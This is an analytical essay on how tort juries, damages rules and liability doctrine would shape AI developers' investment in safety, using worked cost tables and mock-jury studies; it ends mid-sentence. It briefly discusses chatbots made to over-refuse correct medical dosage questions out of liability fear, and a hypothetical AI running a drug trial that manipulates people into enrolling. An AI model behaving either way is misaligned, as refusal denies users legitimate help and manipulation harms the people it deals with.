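# How jury behavior in tort trials would shape incentives for AI safety investment

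## What a jury decides in a tort case, and how that reaches a developer's budget

A tort is a civil wrong for which an injured person can sue for money. American tort law covers almost every risky activity by default, including the development of artificial intelligence. A company that builds an AI system owes reasonable care to the people it foreseeably puts at risk, even if there is no statute on AI. When a suit goes to trial, a jury usually decides whether the company was at fault and how much it must pay.

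Juries decide tort cases mainly in the United States. The Seventh Amendment protects the right to a jury trial in federal civil cases, and most state constitutions have a similar clause. England shares much of the same tort law, but a judge sitting alone decides nearly all injury claims there.

Tort law matters more for AI than for medicines or aircraft, which regulators examine before anyone can sell them. Ramakrishnan argued in a 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, that the common law of torts will largely govern the most advanced AI until regulation grows stronger. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they still expected the prospect of judgments and costly settlements to push companies toward precautions. Whether it does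 depends a good deal on what juries do and what developers expect them to do.

### From complaint to trial

In a hypothetical case, Ana Reyes, a warehouse worker in Fresno, asks a chatbot whether she can take a common painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot's answer is yes. She takes both for three weeks, and her kidneys fail. She sues the developer in a California court.

Her lawyers would probably plead several rules of liability side by side:

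- **Negligence.** The developer is liable if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused her injury.
- **Design defect.** This belongs to products liability, the law of defective goods. Courts use two tests, both of which appear in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for developers and policymakers. Under the risk-utility test a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, usually by comparison with a safer alternative. Under the consumer expectations test it is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
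- **Failure to warn.** The developer did not tell users about a danger that it knew of or should have known of.
- **Strict liability.** The developer pays for the harm even if it took all reasonable care. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a populated area.

Negligence is the safest of these for Reyes. Courts are slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, as van der Merwe and colleagues pointed out. When they wrote, most courts that had faced the question did not treat software as a "product" unless it was part of a physical one. Products liability is also less strict than its reputation suggests, since parts of it closely resemble negligence. There is still little law on these questions. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers that publishes influential restatements of the law, approved its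 *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project only in October 2024.

The developer first asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and considers whether the law gives Reyes a claim, which depends on whether the developer owed her a duty and whether an injury like hers was foreseeable. Judges have considerable latitude in deciding this. Some have shielded gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. In 2025, a federal court in Florida ruled on motions to dismiss in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit against a chatbot developer. Ramakrishnan lists it among the first such suits, along with Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California the same year.

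If the claim survives, discovery begins. Each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side's lawyers question its employees under oath. Suppose the developer's files contain a test report in which the model gave wrong answers to 4% of questions about drug combinations, and an email in which a vice president postponed a filter for such answers to keep a launch date. Reyes's lawyers want documents like these. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026), written by defense lawyers, reports that AI complaints now concentrate on how a company built and tested its system and which safeguards it left out. Discovery can also lead to a claim for punitive damages partway through a case. For complex cases, *Punitive damages*, an Advocate Magazine article for plaintiffs' lawyers, recommends considering whether to leave such damages out of the first complaint and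 add them once discovery has produced supporting facts.

Before trial, the developer can ask the judge to end the case based on the evidence. The judge will do so only if no reasonable juror could find for Reyes.

### What the jurors decide

At trial the judge reads the jury a set of standard instructions. A committee of the Judicial Council of California (2026) prepares the state's official set, known as CACI, and aims for text that an average juror can readily understand. The basic instruction on negligence, CACI 401, is three short paragraphs long as reproduced in Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*. It defines negligence as a failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm. Jurors "must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation.

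The instruction contains nothing about the probability of the harm, the cost of the precaution or the practice of other companies. Lawyers can bring evidence on all of these, but the jurors weigh it without a formula. In legal theory the jury only applies a standard of care that the judge sets, but in a case like this one that leaves the jury to decide nearly everything, including how many drug-combination tests a careful developer would have run and what error rate should have stopped the launch. Industry practice helps the jury decide, because courts treat a failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but following every regulation usually does not clear a defendant.

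The jurors record their answers on a form. The first question in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2025) is whether the defendant was negligent, and the second is whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm. If the jury answers "no" to either, Reyes loses. She needs to show only that her account is more likely true than not. Only nine of the twelve jurors have to agree on each answer, and under the Council's *CACI No. 5022. Introduction to General Verdict Form* (2025) they need not be the same nine on every question.

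Causation is often the hardest part of an AI case to prove. If a thief steals someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that the thief used an AI system, let alone which one. Reyes's chat log shows which system she used, so the developer would more likely argue that she would have taken the painkiller anyway.

The developer would also argue comparative fault, the division of responsibility in percentages, because Reyes ignored the leaflet in the box. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the developer must prove that she was negligent and that her negligence contributed to her harm. The jury then sets her percentage of responsibility, and the judge reduces the damages to match. Jurors can also divide fault among several parties, as a federal jury in Miami did in 2025 in Benavides v. Tesla, a suit over a driver-assistance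 system. In an AI case, the parties might include the developer that built the model and the deployer, the company that offered it to users.

The jury then sets compensatory damages, which are meant to make good the plaintiff's loss. Reyes can document $600,000 in medical bills and lost wages. For pain and suffering, the judge tells jurors that "no fixed standard exists" (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 3905A. Physical Pain, Mental Suffering, and Emotional Distress (Noneconomic Damage)*, 2025). If they award $1.4 million for it, bringing the total to $2 million, and assign Reyes 20% of the fault, the developer owes her $1.6 million.

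### Punitive damages and their limits

Reyes also asks for punitive damages, which punish and deter conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. The usual ground is conscious disregard of a known risk. In California a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for negligence. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages* (2025), malice includes despicable conduct by a defendant who knew the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them, even without a wish to hurt anyone. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or "managing agent" must have committed, authorized or approved the conduct. A managing agent is an employee whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy.

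The vice president's email may well meet that standard. So the test report is evidence both that the developer looked for the danger and that it knew about it. For this sort of reason, Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and therefore calls liability without regulation "in certain respects perverse".

If the jurors find malice, they write in a dollar amount. They again have no formula, but they consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award relates to the plaintiff's harm and what sum would deter a company of this size. Suppose they write $40 million.

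That number is unlikely to stand. The trial judge can cut an award or order a new trial, and the losing side can appeal. The leading case on how far courts should go in cutting awards is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm, Curtis Campbell's car insurer, had refused to settle an accident claim against him within his $50,000 policy limit, and the claim ended in a judgment of $185,849. State Farm eventually paid all of it, but Campbell and his wife sued the company for bad faith. The jury awarded them $2.6 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages, according to a case note by the law firm Proskauer (2003). The trial judge reduced both, cutting the compensatory damages to $1 million. Utah's highest court restored the $145 million. The U.S. Supreme Court then held that awarding $145 million in punitive damages on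 $1 million of compensation violated the constitutional guarantee of due process.

The Court declined to set a fixed maximum, but it said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional, that four to one might be close to the line, and that one to one may be the limit when compensation is substantial. For Reyes, with $1.6 million in compensation, a nine-to-one ratio would allow $14.4 million in punitive damages and a one-to-one ratio would allow $1.6 million, both far below $40 million.

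Many states add their own caps. The table shows Reyes's case under some of the caps listed in *Damages Caps in Product Liability Cases* (2024), a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker. It keeps her compensation at $1.6 million in every state, although states also differ in how they treat a plaintiff's own fault.

| State | Cap on punitive damages in product cases | Most that Reyes could receive under the cap |
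|---|---|---|
| California, New York | None | No cap, only the constitutional limit |
| New Jersey | $350,000 or five times compensation, whichever is greater | $8 million |
| Florida | $500,000 or three times compensation, whichever is greater | $4.8 million |
| Virginia | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Nebraska | Punitive damages not allowed | $0 |

Florida's cap on punitive damages also depends on what the defendant knew. It rises to the greater of $2 million or four times compensatory damages if the defendant actually knew of the danger and acted solely for unreasonable financial gain.

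Sharkey (2024), in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, criticized ratio limits on punitive damages, arguing that the focus on proportionality has led courts to overlook another purpose of these damages, which is to make a company bear the cost of widespread harm. This objection seems especially relevant to software that millions of people use. If the same wrong answer injured fifty people and only Reyes sued, a multiple of her loss might fall well short of the total harm. Jurors may consider the harm to the other forty-nine when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, but the Constitution forbids them to punish the developer for it directly.

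### Why verdicts matter when most suits settle

A jury would probably never hear Reyes's case. The vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, because litigation is slow and expensive for both sides. But the settlement amount depends on what the parties think a jury would have decided.

The developer does better by settling for any sum below *pJ* + *C*(developer), where *p* is the chance that the plaintiff wins, *J* is the average judgment if she does (after any cuts by judges), and *C* is what each side would still have to spend on the case. The plaintiff does better by accepting any sum above *pJ* − *C*(plaintiff). With a 40% chance of an $8 million judgment, *pJ* is $3.2 million. If the developer would spend another $1.5 million and Reyes another $700,000, any settlement between $2.5 million and $4.7 million leaves both better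 off. If the vice president's email raises the chance to 60% and the average judgment to $10 million, the range rises by $2.8 million, to between $5.3 million and $7.5 million, before a jury has been picked.

The calculation assumes the two sides make roughly the same estimates. With a new technology they may not, because there are few past verdicts to go by. This is one reason courts hold bellwether trials, in which they try a few of many similar suits early to see how juries respond. A single verdict can change the settlement value of hundreds of pending claims.

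Liability insurers use the same estimates to set premiums, which depend on what they expect to pay in settlements and judgments. Verdicts against other companies can therefore affect a developer's premium before anyone has sued it. But Wilson Elser's *Punitive Damages Review* (2018), a survey by another law firm, lists punitive damages as generally uninsurable in California, Florida and Illinois, so the company has to pay them itself.

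When a developer budgets for safety, it weighs the cost of a precaution against the verdicts it expects the precaution to prevent. Suppose the postponed filter costs $5 million a year and would prevent thirty serious injuries. If one injured user in five brings a claim, and each claim costs the developer $3 million on average, the filter saves $18 million and pays for itself. If only one in thirty does, the filter saves $3 million, and the developer needs some other reason to buy it. Liability also gives a company no financial reason to guard against damage beyond what it can pay. Lawyers call a defendant with too few assets to pay "judgment-proof", and even a rich developer would be judgment-proof after a large enough catastrophe.

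### Three ways to respond

The filter is an example of **safety investment**, spending that lowers the chance or severity of harm. It reduces the developer's expected bill because fewer people get hurt.

A developer can also lower its liability costs by improving its odds in front of a jury. It might convene a committee to review the drug-combination results, write a careful memo on why the risk was acceptable, and send sensitive discussions through its lawyers. Records made to influence a later verdict, without changing the risk itself, are **defensive documentation**, and they leave the chatbot's error rate at 4%. Declining to run the test comes from the same motive but can be worse, because the developer can't fix an error it hasn't found.

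Or the developer can choose **withdrawal**, which means not releasing a product, or delaying, restricting or discontinuing it, because of liability. Here the chatbot might refuse all questions about medicines. That would have protected Reyes, but it would also have denied correct answers to other users, who perhaps had no pharmacist to ask.

Real measures do not always fit just one of these categories. The 4% test report would be part of a safety investment if it had led to the filter, but defensive documentation if the developer had filed it away to show a jury that it had tested. The report would read the same either way, so people outside the company would have difficulty telling which it was.

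## What economic models predict when juries make mistakes

Economists treat a developer's choice among these responses as a cost problem. In the standard model, spending more on care lowers the chance of an accident, and a firm spends the amount that minimizes its expected total cost, including whatever a jury would make it pay after an accident. Real companies are less calculating and care about more than money, so the models can't predict what any one of them will do. But they help separate the jury mistakes that would change a firm's conduct from those that would only change who pays.

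### The Hand formula and a jury that never errs

The usual starting point is a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Under this test, a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident without it (*P*) times the loss the accident would cause (*L*). Rhee traces the economic theory of deterrence back to this opinion in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages*. Economists apply the test to each additional precaution, so a firm should keep adding precautions as long as the next one costs less than the harm it prevents.

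Suppose the developer from Reyes's case is deciding how much to test its next chatbot, and one serious failure would cause users $100 million in harm. The developer has four options.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Light | $0.5m | 1% | $1.0m | $1.5m |
| Thorough | $0.8m | 0.5% | $0.5m | $1.3m |
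| Exhaustive | $1.6m | 0.3% | $0.3m | $1.9m |

Moving from light to thorough care costs $0.3 million and prevents $0.5 million of expected harm, so Hand's test requires it. Moving from thorough to exhaustive care costs another $0.8 million and prevents only another $0.2 million of expected harm, so thorough care is best for society.

California jurors never see this formula, but suppose a jury applied it perfectly. After an accident, it would hold the firm liable if the firm had taken no care or light care, and clear it otherwise. Thorough care would then cost the firm $0.8 million in total. Light care would have an expected cost of $1.5 million, including a 1% chance of paying $100 million, so the firm would choose thorough care.

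A jury that finds fault after every accident, however careful the firm was, induces the same care as a jury that never errs. Such a jury in effect imposes strict liability, so the firm's costs equal society's and thorough care is still its cheapest option.

But the firm's costs rise from $0.8 million to $1.3 million. If the chatbot earns $1 million before these costs, the firm will release it under the error-free jury and withdraw it under the jury that makes mistakes. Withdrawal is the right result if the chatbot's total benefit is $1 million, because the chatbot costs society $1.3 million. If users also get $2 million of benefit that they don't pay for, withdrawal loses society a net gain of $1.7 million.

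### An uncertain standard

A firm rarely knows in advance where a jury will draw the line. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out what that does to its incentives, a year before their journal article on the subject, Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Let *x* be the amount of risk the firm takes, *h*(*x*) the expected harm to others, and *F*(*x*) the chance that a jury would find that much risk unacceptable. At the socially best level, *x*\*, the firm's gain from taking slightly more risk is

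[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] *h*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) *h*(*x*\*),

where the prime marks show how fast each quantity rises with risk. The first term is the share of the added harm that the firm expects to escape paying for, and it pushes the firm toward too much risk. The second is there because extra risk raises the chance of paying for the whole harm, including the part that even a careful firm would have caused. It pushes the firm toward too little risk. Either term can be larger. Calfee and Craswell showed that firms may take excessive care even if the jury's errors are symmetrical around the right standard, so errors in the two directions need not cancel out.

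The next table gives the developer's expected cost under four juries, with the cheapest option in bold. After an accident, the "uncertain" jury has a 100% chance of finding the firm liable if it took no care, 80% if it took light care, 50% if thorough and 10% if exhaustive. In the last column, the chance of liability is 40% whatever the firm did, perhaps because most victims never learn that a chatbot caused their injury.

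| Care | Never errs | Always finds fault | Uncertain | 40% regardless of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m | **$0.8m** |
| Light | $1.5m | $1.5m | $1.3m | $0.9m |
| Thorough | **$0.8m** | **$1.3m** | **$1.05m** | $1.0m |
| Exhaustive | $1.6m | $1.9m | $1.63m | $1.72m |

The firm takes thorough care when it faces the uncertain jury, even though that jury makes many mistakes, but takes no care when it faces a flat 40% chance of liability (last column). The two juries are almost equally likely to hold a firm liable if it takes thorough care. The firm's choices differ because care lowers its chance of being held liable only with the uncertain jury.

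Jurors can also divide the loss between parties. Calfee and Craswell noted that their model covers comparative fault if *F*(*x*) stands for the share of the loss that the jury assigns to the defendant. But a developer and a deployer may both be able to prevent the same harm. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models this for a professional, such as a doctor, who relies on an AI system that sometimes produces false information. The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy, which the professional can't observe, and the professional decides whether to check the output. If the professional pays for harm to others, he has the right incentive to check, but the developer has no reason to invest. If the developer pays, it invests, but the professional has less reason to check. Making the professional pay is better only where his checking is critical,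 and the advantage shrinks once the system is accurate enough to use without checking. The best division of fault may therefore change from one version of an AI system to the next.

### Hindsight bias

Neither model includes hindsight bias, which psychologists have measured in the laboratory, but it is easy to add. Jurors who know that an accident happened may overestimate how likely it was beforehand. If they multiplied every risk in the example by five, they would think exhaustive care would have cut the risk from 2.5% to 1.5%, preventing $1 million of expected harm for an extra $0.8 million. Under Hand's test, they would then find the firm negligent for stopping at thorough care.

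The firm could satisfy these jurors by spending $1.6 million on exhaustive care. It does better to take thorough care and lose any lawsuit, for a total expected cost of $1.3 million. Hindsight bias has raised the firm's expected costs, and perhaps driven it from the market, without changing how much care it takes. This result depends on the cost of exhaustive care. If exhaustive care cost $1.2 million, the firm would take it to escape liability, and the total cost to society would rise from $1.3 million to $1.5 million.

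### Punitive damages as a multiplier

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should then equal the harm divided by the probability of liability. If a firm is held liable for one accident in four, it should pay four times the harm each time, an example from Craswell (1999), *Deterrence and Damages*.

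If the jury has a flat 40% chance of finding fault, multiplying damages by 2.5 makes the firm's expected costs equal to those under a jury that always finds fault, so the firm goes back to thorough care.

With the uncertain jury, a large multiplier makes the firm spend too much on care. If jurors award five times the harm whenever they find liability, thorough care costs the firm $2.05 million and exhaustive care costs it $1.75 million. The firm therefore picks exhaustive care, which costs society $1.9 million when $1.3 million would have been enough. Any multiplier above about 3.6 has this effect. Care already lowers the firm's chance of being found liable, and the multiplier also strengthens that incentive. Calfee and Craswell showed that in such cases the best constant multiplier is always smaller than the standard formula implies, and may be less than one.

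A fivefold total means four dollars of punitive damages for every dollar of compensation, which may be close to the constitutional limit under State Farm. At a one-to-one ratio, the total doubles and the firm still chooses thorough care. The overshoot also requires juries to punish firms that were reasonably careful. If juries award punitive damages only after no care or light care, thorough care still costs $1.05 million and remains the best choice. A developer may not count on this if it doubts that jurors can tell thorough care from light care.

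Jurors do not set punitive damages by estimating the chance that a defendant would escape liability, and Polinsky and Shavell found that the law's emphasis on reprehensible conduct and the defendant's wealth is in tension with deterrence. They were also not confident that such awards punish the right people, since shareholders and customers often pay them while the culpable employees are penalized no more than they would be otherwise. *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard* (Diamond, 1997) reached a compatible result for firms that decide rationally: any punitive award lowers efficiency if the firm already bears the full social cost of its decision, but punitive damages may help if compensation falls short of that cost.

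### Paperwork and missing tests

In Calfee and Craswell's model, the firm can improve its odds in court only by taking less risk. A developer can also improve its odds with defensive documentation. Suppose that spending $0.1 million on memos and review meetings halves the chance of liability at every level of care but leaves the risk unchanged. Suppose also that damages equal the harm and that the jury is the uncertain one.

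Light care with paperwork now costs the firm $1.0 million, including expected damages. Thorough care costs $1.05 million, or $1.025 million with paperwork. The firm therefore chooses light care and paperwork, and the chance of an accident doubles from 0.5% to 1%. Without paperwork, moving from light to thorough care costs $0.3 million and saves $0.55 million in expected damages. Paperwork halves that saving to $0.275 million, which is less than the extra care costs.

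The margin is only $25,000, and it disappears if the paperwork reduces the chance of liability by less than about 45%. Paperwork also has no value if the jury always finds the firm at fault. If damages were five times the harm, the firm would choose thorough care with paperwork, at a cost of $1.525 million. Excessive damages and persuasive paperwork can partly offset each other, although the money spent on the paperwork is still wasted.

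Ramakrishnan is more worried about records that a developer never makes. A test report like the one in Reyes's case can expose a company to punitive damages and help plaintiffs prove that the product caused the injury. This gives the company a reason not to test and, if it has already found a problem, not to investigate further or tell anyone. The risk of bad publicity gives it much the same reason even without a lawsuit, but liability strengthens that reason. Regulators can demand tests or reports from manufacturers of cars and chemicals. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, though he notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to disclose their safety protocols.

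A small addition to the example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the firm has taken thorough care and can run a $20,000 test that would uncover a flaw and cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, sparing society $100,000 of expected harm. If the test has no effect on the jury, the firm's expected cost falls from $1.05 million to $1.02 million, and it runs the test. If the test report would lead jurors to double the damages, the expected cost rises to $1.22 million, and the firm does not run it. An increase in damages of about 15% is enough to change the firm's decision.

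But Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the firm could also show jurors the report as evidence of its diligence. If that reduced the chance of liability from 50% to below about 29%, the firm would run the test even with doubled damages. The argument therefore depends on how jurors react to a company that found a danger and fixed only part of it, which theory can't settle.

Strict liability would not remove the problem, because evidence of what the company knew would still affect punitive damages and probably awards for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could even make the problem worse, because the need to prove causation favors the riskier way of releasing a model. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, its logs can show who used the model in a cyberattack, but if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can run a copy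 and victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a jury might at least hold the decision to publish the weights against the developer.

### When the firm cannot pay

All of this assumes that the firm has $100 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes firms whose assets are smaller than their liability. An injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat liability of $100,000 like liability of $30,000, because it can lose no more than it has. Such firms may take too little care, and may also enter risky businesses they should stay out of.

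If the developer has $45 million in assets, it takes no care under strict liability. Its expected cost is $0.9 million with no care (a 2% chance of losing everything), $0.95 million with light care and $1.025 million with thorough care. Under negligence with an error-free jury, thorough care is the cheapest choice, at $0.8 million. Strict liability induces thorough care only if the developer has more than $60 million, whereas negligence does so above $40 million. Shavell explained that this gap arises because proper care frees the developer from liability altogether under negligence, but only makes liability less likely under strict liability.

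The effect of hindsight bias therefore depends on whether the firm can pay damages. A jury that always finds fault does not reduce the care taken by a firm that can pay, but it removes the only reason for the firm with $45 million to be careful.

Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found the opposite ranking when care costs money, with strict liability producing more care than negligence. One explanation is that a firm facing bankruptcy would have lost the money anyway. Developers pay for care mostly with money, so this is a serious qualification in general, but care in the example costs so little relative to assets that treating it as a monetary cost changes each figure by $5,000 or less.

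A firm with few assets has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Coverage restores the firm's incentive to take care if insurers can observe how careful it is and price accordingly, but weakens that incentive if they can't. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found the same for mandatory insurance, and added that such requirements may shut out firms with low assets whose activities would have been worthwhile.

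Damages from AI may be far larger. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. One creates a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but creates a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything if either disaster happened, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might find it not liable if it had chosen the safer one. He adds that negligence also helps the company's lawyers argue for safety, because they can tell its leaders that good safety practice offers some protection from ruin.

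He gives a more detailed version in a footnote, with assets of $5 billion, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion and three safety regimes. The table treats each price as the total cost of that regime. The last column assumes that a jury always finds the firm liable.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100m |
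| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

Society would want the comprehensive regime, but under strict liability the firm chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely the court's standard of reasonable care tracks the reductions in risk.

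The numbers only partly support his argument. Even if the comprehensive regime guaranteed that a jury would clear the firm, it would cost $200 million, more than three times what the firm expects to pay under the basic regime. The advanced regime has an expected cost of $50 million plus $25 million times the chance of liability, so it is cheaper than the basic regime only if that chance is below 40%. Negligence liability could therefore move this firm from the basic regime to the advanced one, but not to the level society needs.

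A richer firm would choose the comprehensive regime. Under a negligence rule, if the jury were certain to find the advanced regime negligent and the comprehensive one not negligent, the firm would make that choice once its assets passed $30 billion. Under strict liability the threshold would be $37.5 billion, so negligence has a modest advantage in this example.

Liability can also make a firm more reckless after a disaster. A developer that expects an earlier accident to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it may take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection and thinks it could be rational for a company racing to build superhuman AI but catastrophic for everyone else.

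### Strict liability or negligence?

The best-known case for the opposite rule, strict liability, comes from the law professor Gabriel Weil. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he starts from the claim that liability directly addresses the main policy problem of frontier AI. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that negligence is too narrow to do this. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip, or the choice of such a heavy car, was worth the danger to others. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly. They would check whether a developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all. If no established technique would have prevented the harm, the victim would get nothing. Strict liability makes the developer take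 this remaining risk into account when it decides whether to release the system.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence covers the decision to release a model, not only how carefully the company does it. Pennsylvania's highest court held in Lance v. Wyeth that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use, and he sees no reason to treat a dangerous model differently. Jurors receive a broad instruction on reasonable care, and he doubts that they would sympathize with a company that justified releasing a system by saying nobody could predict what it would do. He looked for an AI developer that had tried this defense and found none. In Raine, for example, OpenAI relied on its testing and safeguards. This is weak evidence because so few of these suits have gone far, but his reading of the jury's task fits the California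 instruction, which does not distinguish between how carefully a company acts and whether it should act at all.

Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about benefits. Strict liability makes a developer pay all the costs of its product, although it collects only some of the benefits. Ramakrishnan's example is a chatbot that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses a correct answer for self-harm, it will make the chatbot refuse too often. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, replies that if AI is worth its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and carry on at roughly the same pace. He would also subsidize AI development that benefits people who don't pay for it. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't stop the chatbot from refusing dosage questions too often, because refusing would still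 save the company money. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answers would help, and he doubts that a legislature could design one.

Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument if juries are reasonably accurate. The more often they blame careful developers, the more negligence works like strict liability in practice, and the smaller its advantage. He concedes that errors and litigation costs could also make negligence too discouraging, and suggests that judges may have to dismiss more claims before trial.

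A narrower rule might avoid some of these objections. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticizes strict liability across the board, but the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes it only for frontier developers that cause catastrophic harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw a clear line around dangerous capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify, but a model that finds flaws in complicated code is a less clear case. Developers are also most likely to be judgment-proof when the harm is catastrophic, so strict liability has the least effect on their care in those cases.

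Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter harms too large for anyone to pay for. He proposes charging developers earlier, through punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial fails to recruit enough volunteers honestly and manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and also for the risk, revealed by the incident, that a similar system might cause far worse harm.

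This could close the gap in the footnote example, but only if near misses are common. Suppose there are 400 of them for every $200 billion catastrophe. An extra $500 million in damages for each would make the developer bear the full expected cost, and a company with $5 billion could pay that several times. If there are only ten, each would have to cost $20 billion, four times what the company has. Weil makes the same point with ratios of 1,000 and ten, and says that rare warning shots might call for a system of prior approval instead. The developer's precautions must also reduce both catastrophes and near misses. If it prevents only the small, visible failures, it pays less in damages while the large risk remains.

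The awards would be hard to fit into present law. If the injured volunteers lost $5 million, $500 million in punitive damages would be a hundred times their compensation, far above the single-digit ratios that the Supreme Court considers acceptable. California would also require proof of malice, and someone would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never occurred. Weil hopes that safety researchers will develop methods for this, but under current procedure jurors would make the estimate after weeks of hearing about a real but smaller accident.

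## Experiments on hindsight in judging precautions

The fivefold exaggeration of risk in the chatbot example was only an assumption. Psychologists have measured how knowing about an accident changes people's view of a precaution. They mostly use mock jurors, research participants who decide a written or filmed case as if on a jury.

Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups. One group hears about a danger and decides whether a precaution is worth its cost. The other hears much the same facts, learns that nobody took the precaution and that an accident followed, and decides whether the defendant was at fault. The law requires jurors to judge by what the defendant could have known beforehand, so the two groups should reach similar answers. Court records can't provide this comparison, because every real jury knows about the accident.

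### A flood in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested 76 Stanford undergraduates with a half-hour audio recording and slides. In the scenario, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator through the winter to raise it if the river threatens to flood. The foresight group heard a planning committee discuss this decision, while the hindsight group heard a trial in which a bakery sued the city because a loose barge and ice had jammed under the bridge and flooded its property. Six witnesses gave essentially the same testimony in both versions.

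The experiment used the Hand formula. Participants were told that the operator would cost $100,000 a year and that a flood would cause $1 million in damage, so they had to estimate only the probability of a flood. The instructions told them to favor the operator, or hold the city liable, if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

In the foresight group, 6 of 25 participants (24%) would have hired the operator. In the hindsight group, 29 of 51 (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. About half of the hindsight group also heard a warning from the judge about hindsight, but the warning made no noticeable difference.

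Hindsight changed estimates of risk much less than it changed verdicts. The mean estimate, calculated from the averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report, was about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight. This difference more than doubled the share of participants against the city because the two figures fall on either side of the 10% threshold. The testimony also made the case close. One retired dock inspector recalled boats breaking loose four or five times in 40 years, but the river had never risen as high as the new bridge. Hindsight would presumably matter less to a defendant whose precautions were clearly adequate or clearly poor.

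The experiment was small, and its results are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that some participants may have decided who should win and then picked a number above or below 10% to match. They added that the foresight group might be the one in error, if people underestimate dangers that have not yet materialized. Even then, a defendant who made this ordinary mistake would be judged by jurors who no longer made it, because they knew the harm had occurred.

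### The railroad study

*Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) used a larger and more representative sample of 277 jury-eligible citizens. *What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) compared the same citizens with 95 state judges, so the two papers are not independent evidence about jurors.

In one experiment, a federal safety agency had ordered a railroad to stop running trains over a hazardous section of track until it made repairs, which would cost $2.3 million. The foresight group decided whether to lift the order. The hindsight group was told that the trains had kept running, legally, because the order had not yet taken effect, and that one had derailed and spilled detergent into a river. This group decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages, which its instructions allowed only if the railroad had consciously disregarded a grave and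 foreseeable danger.

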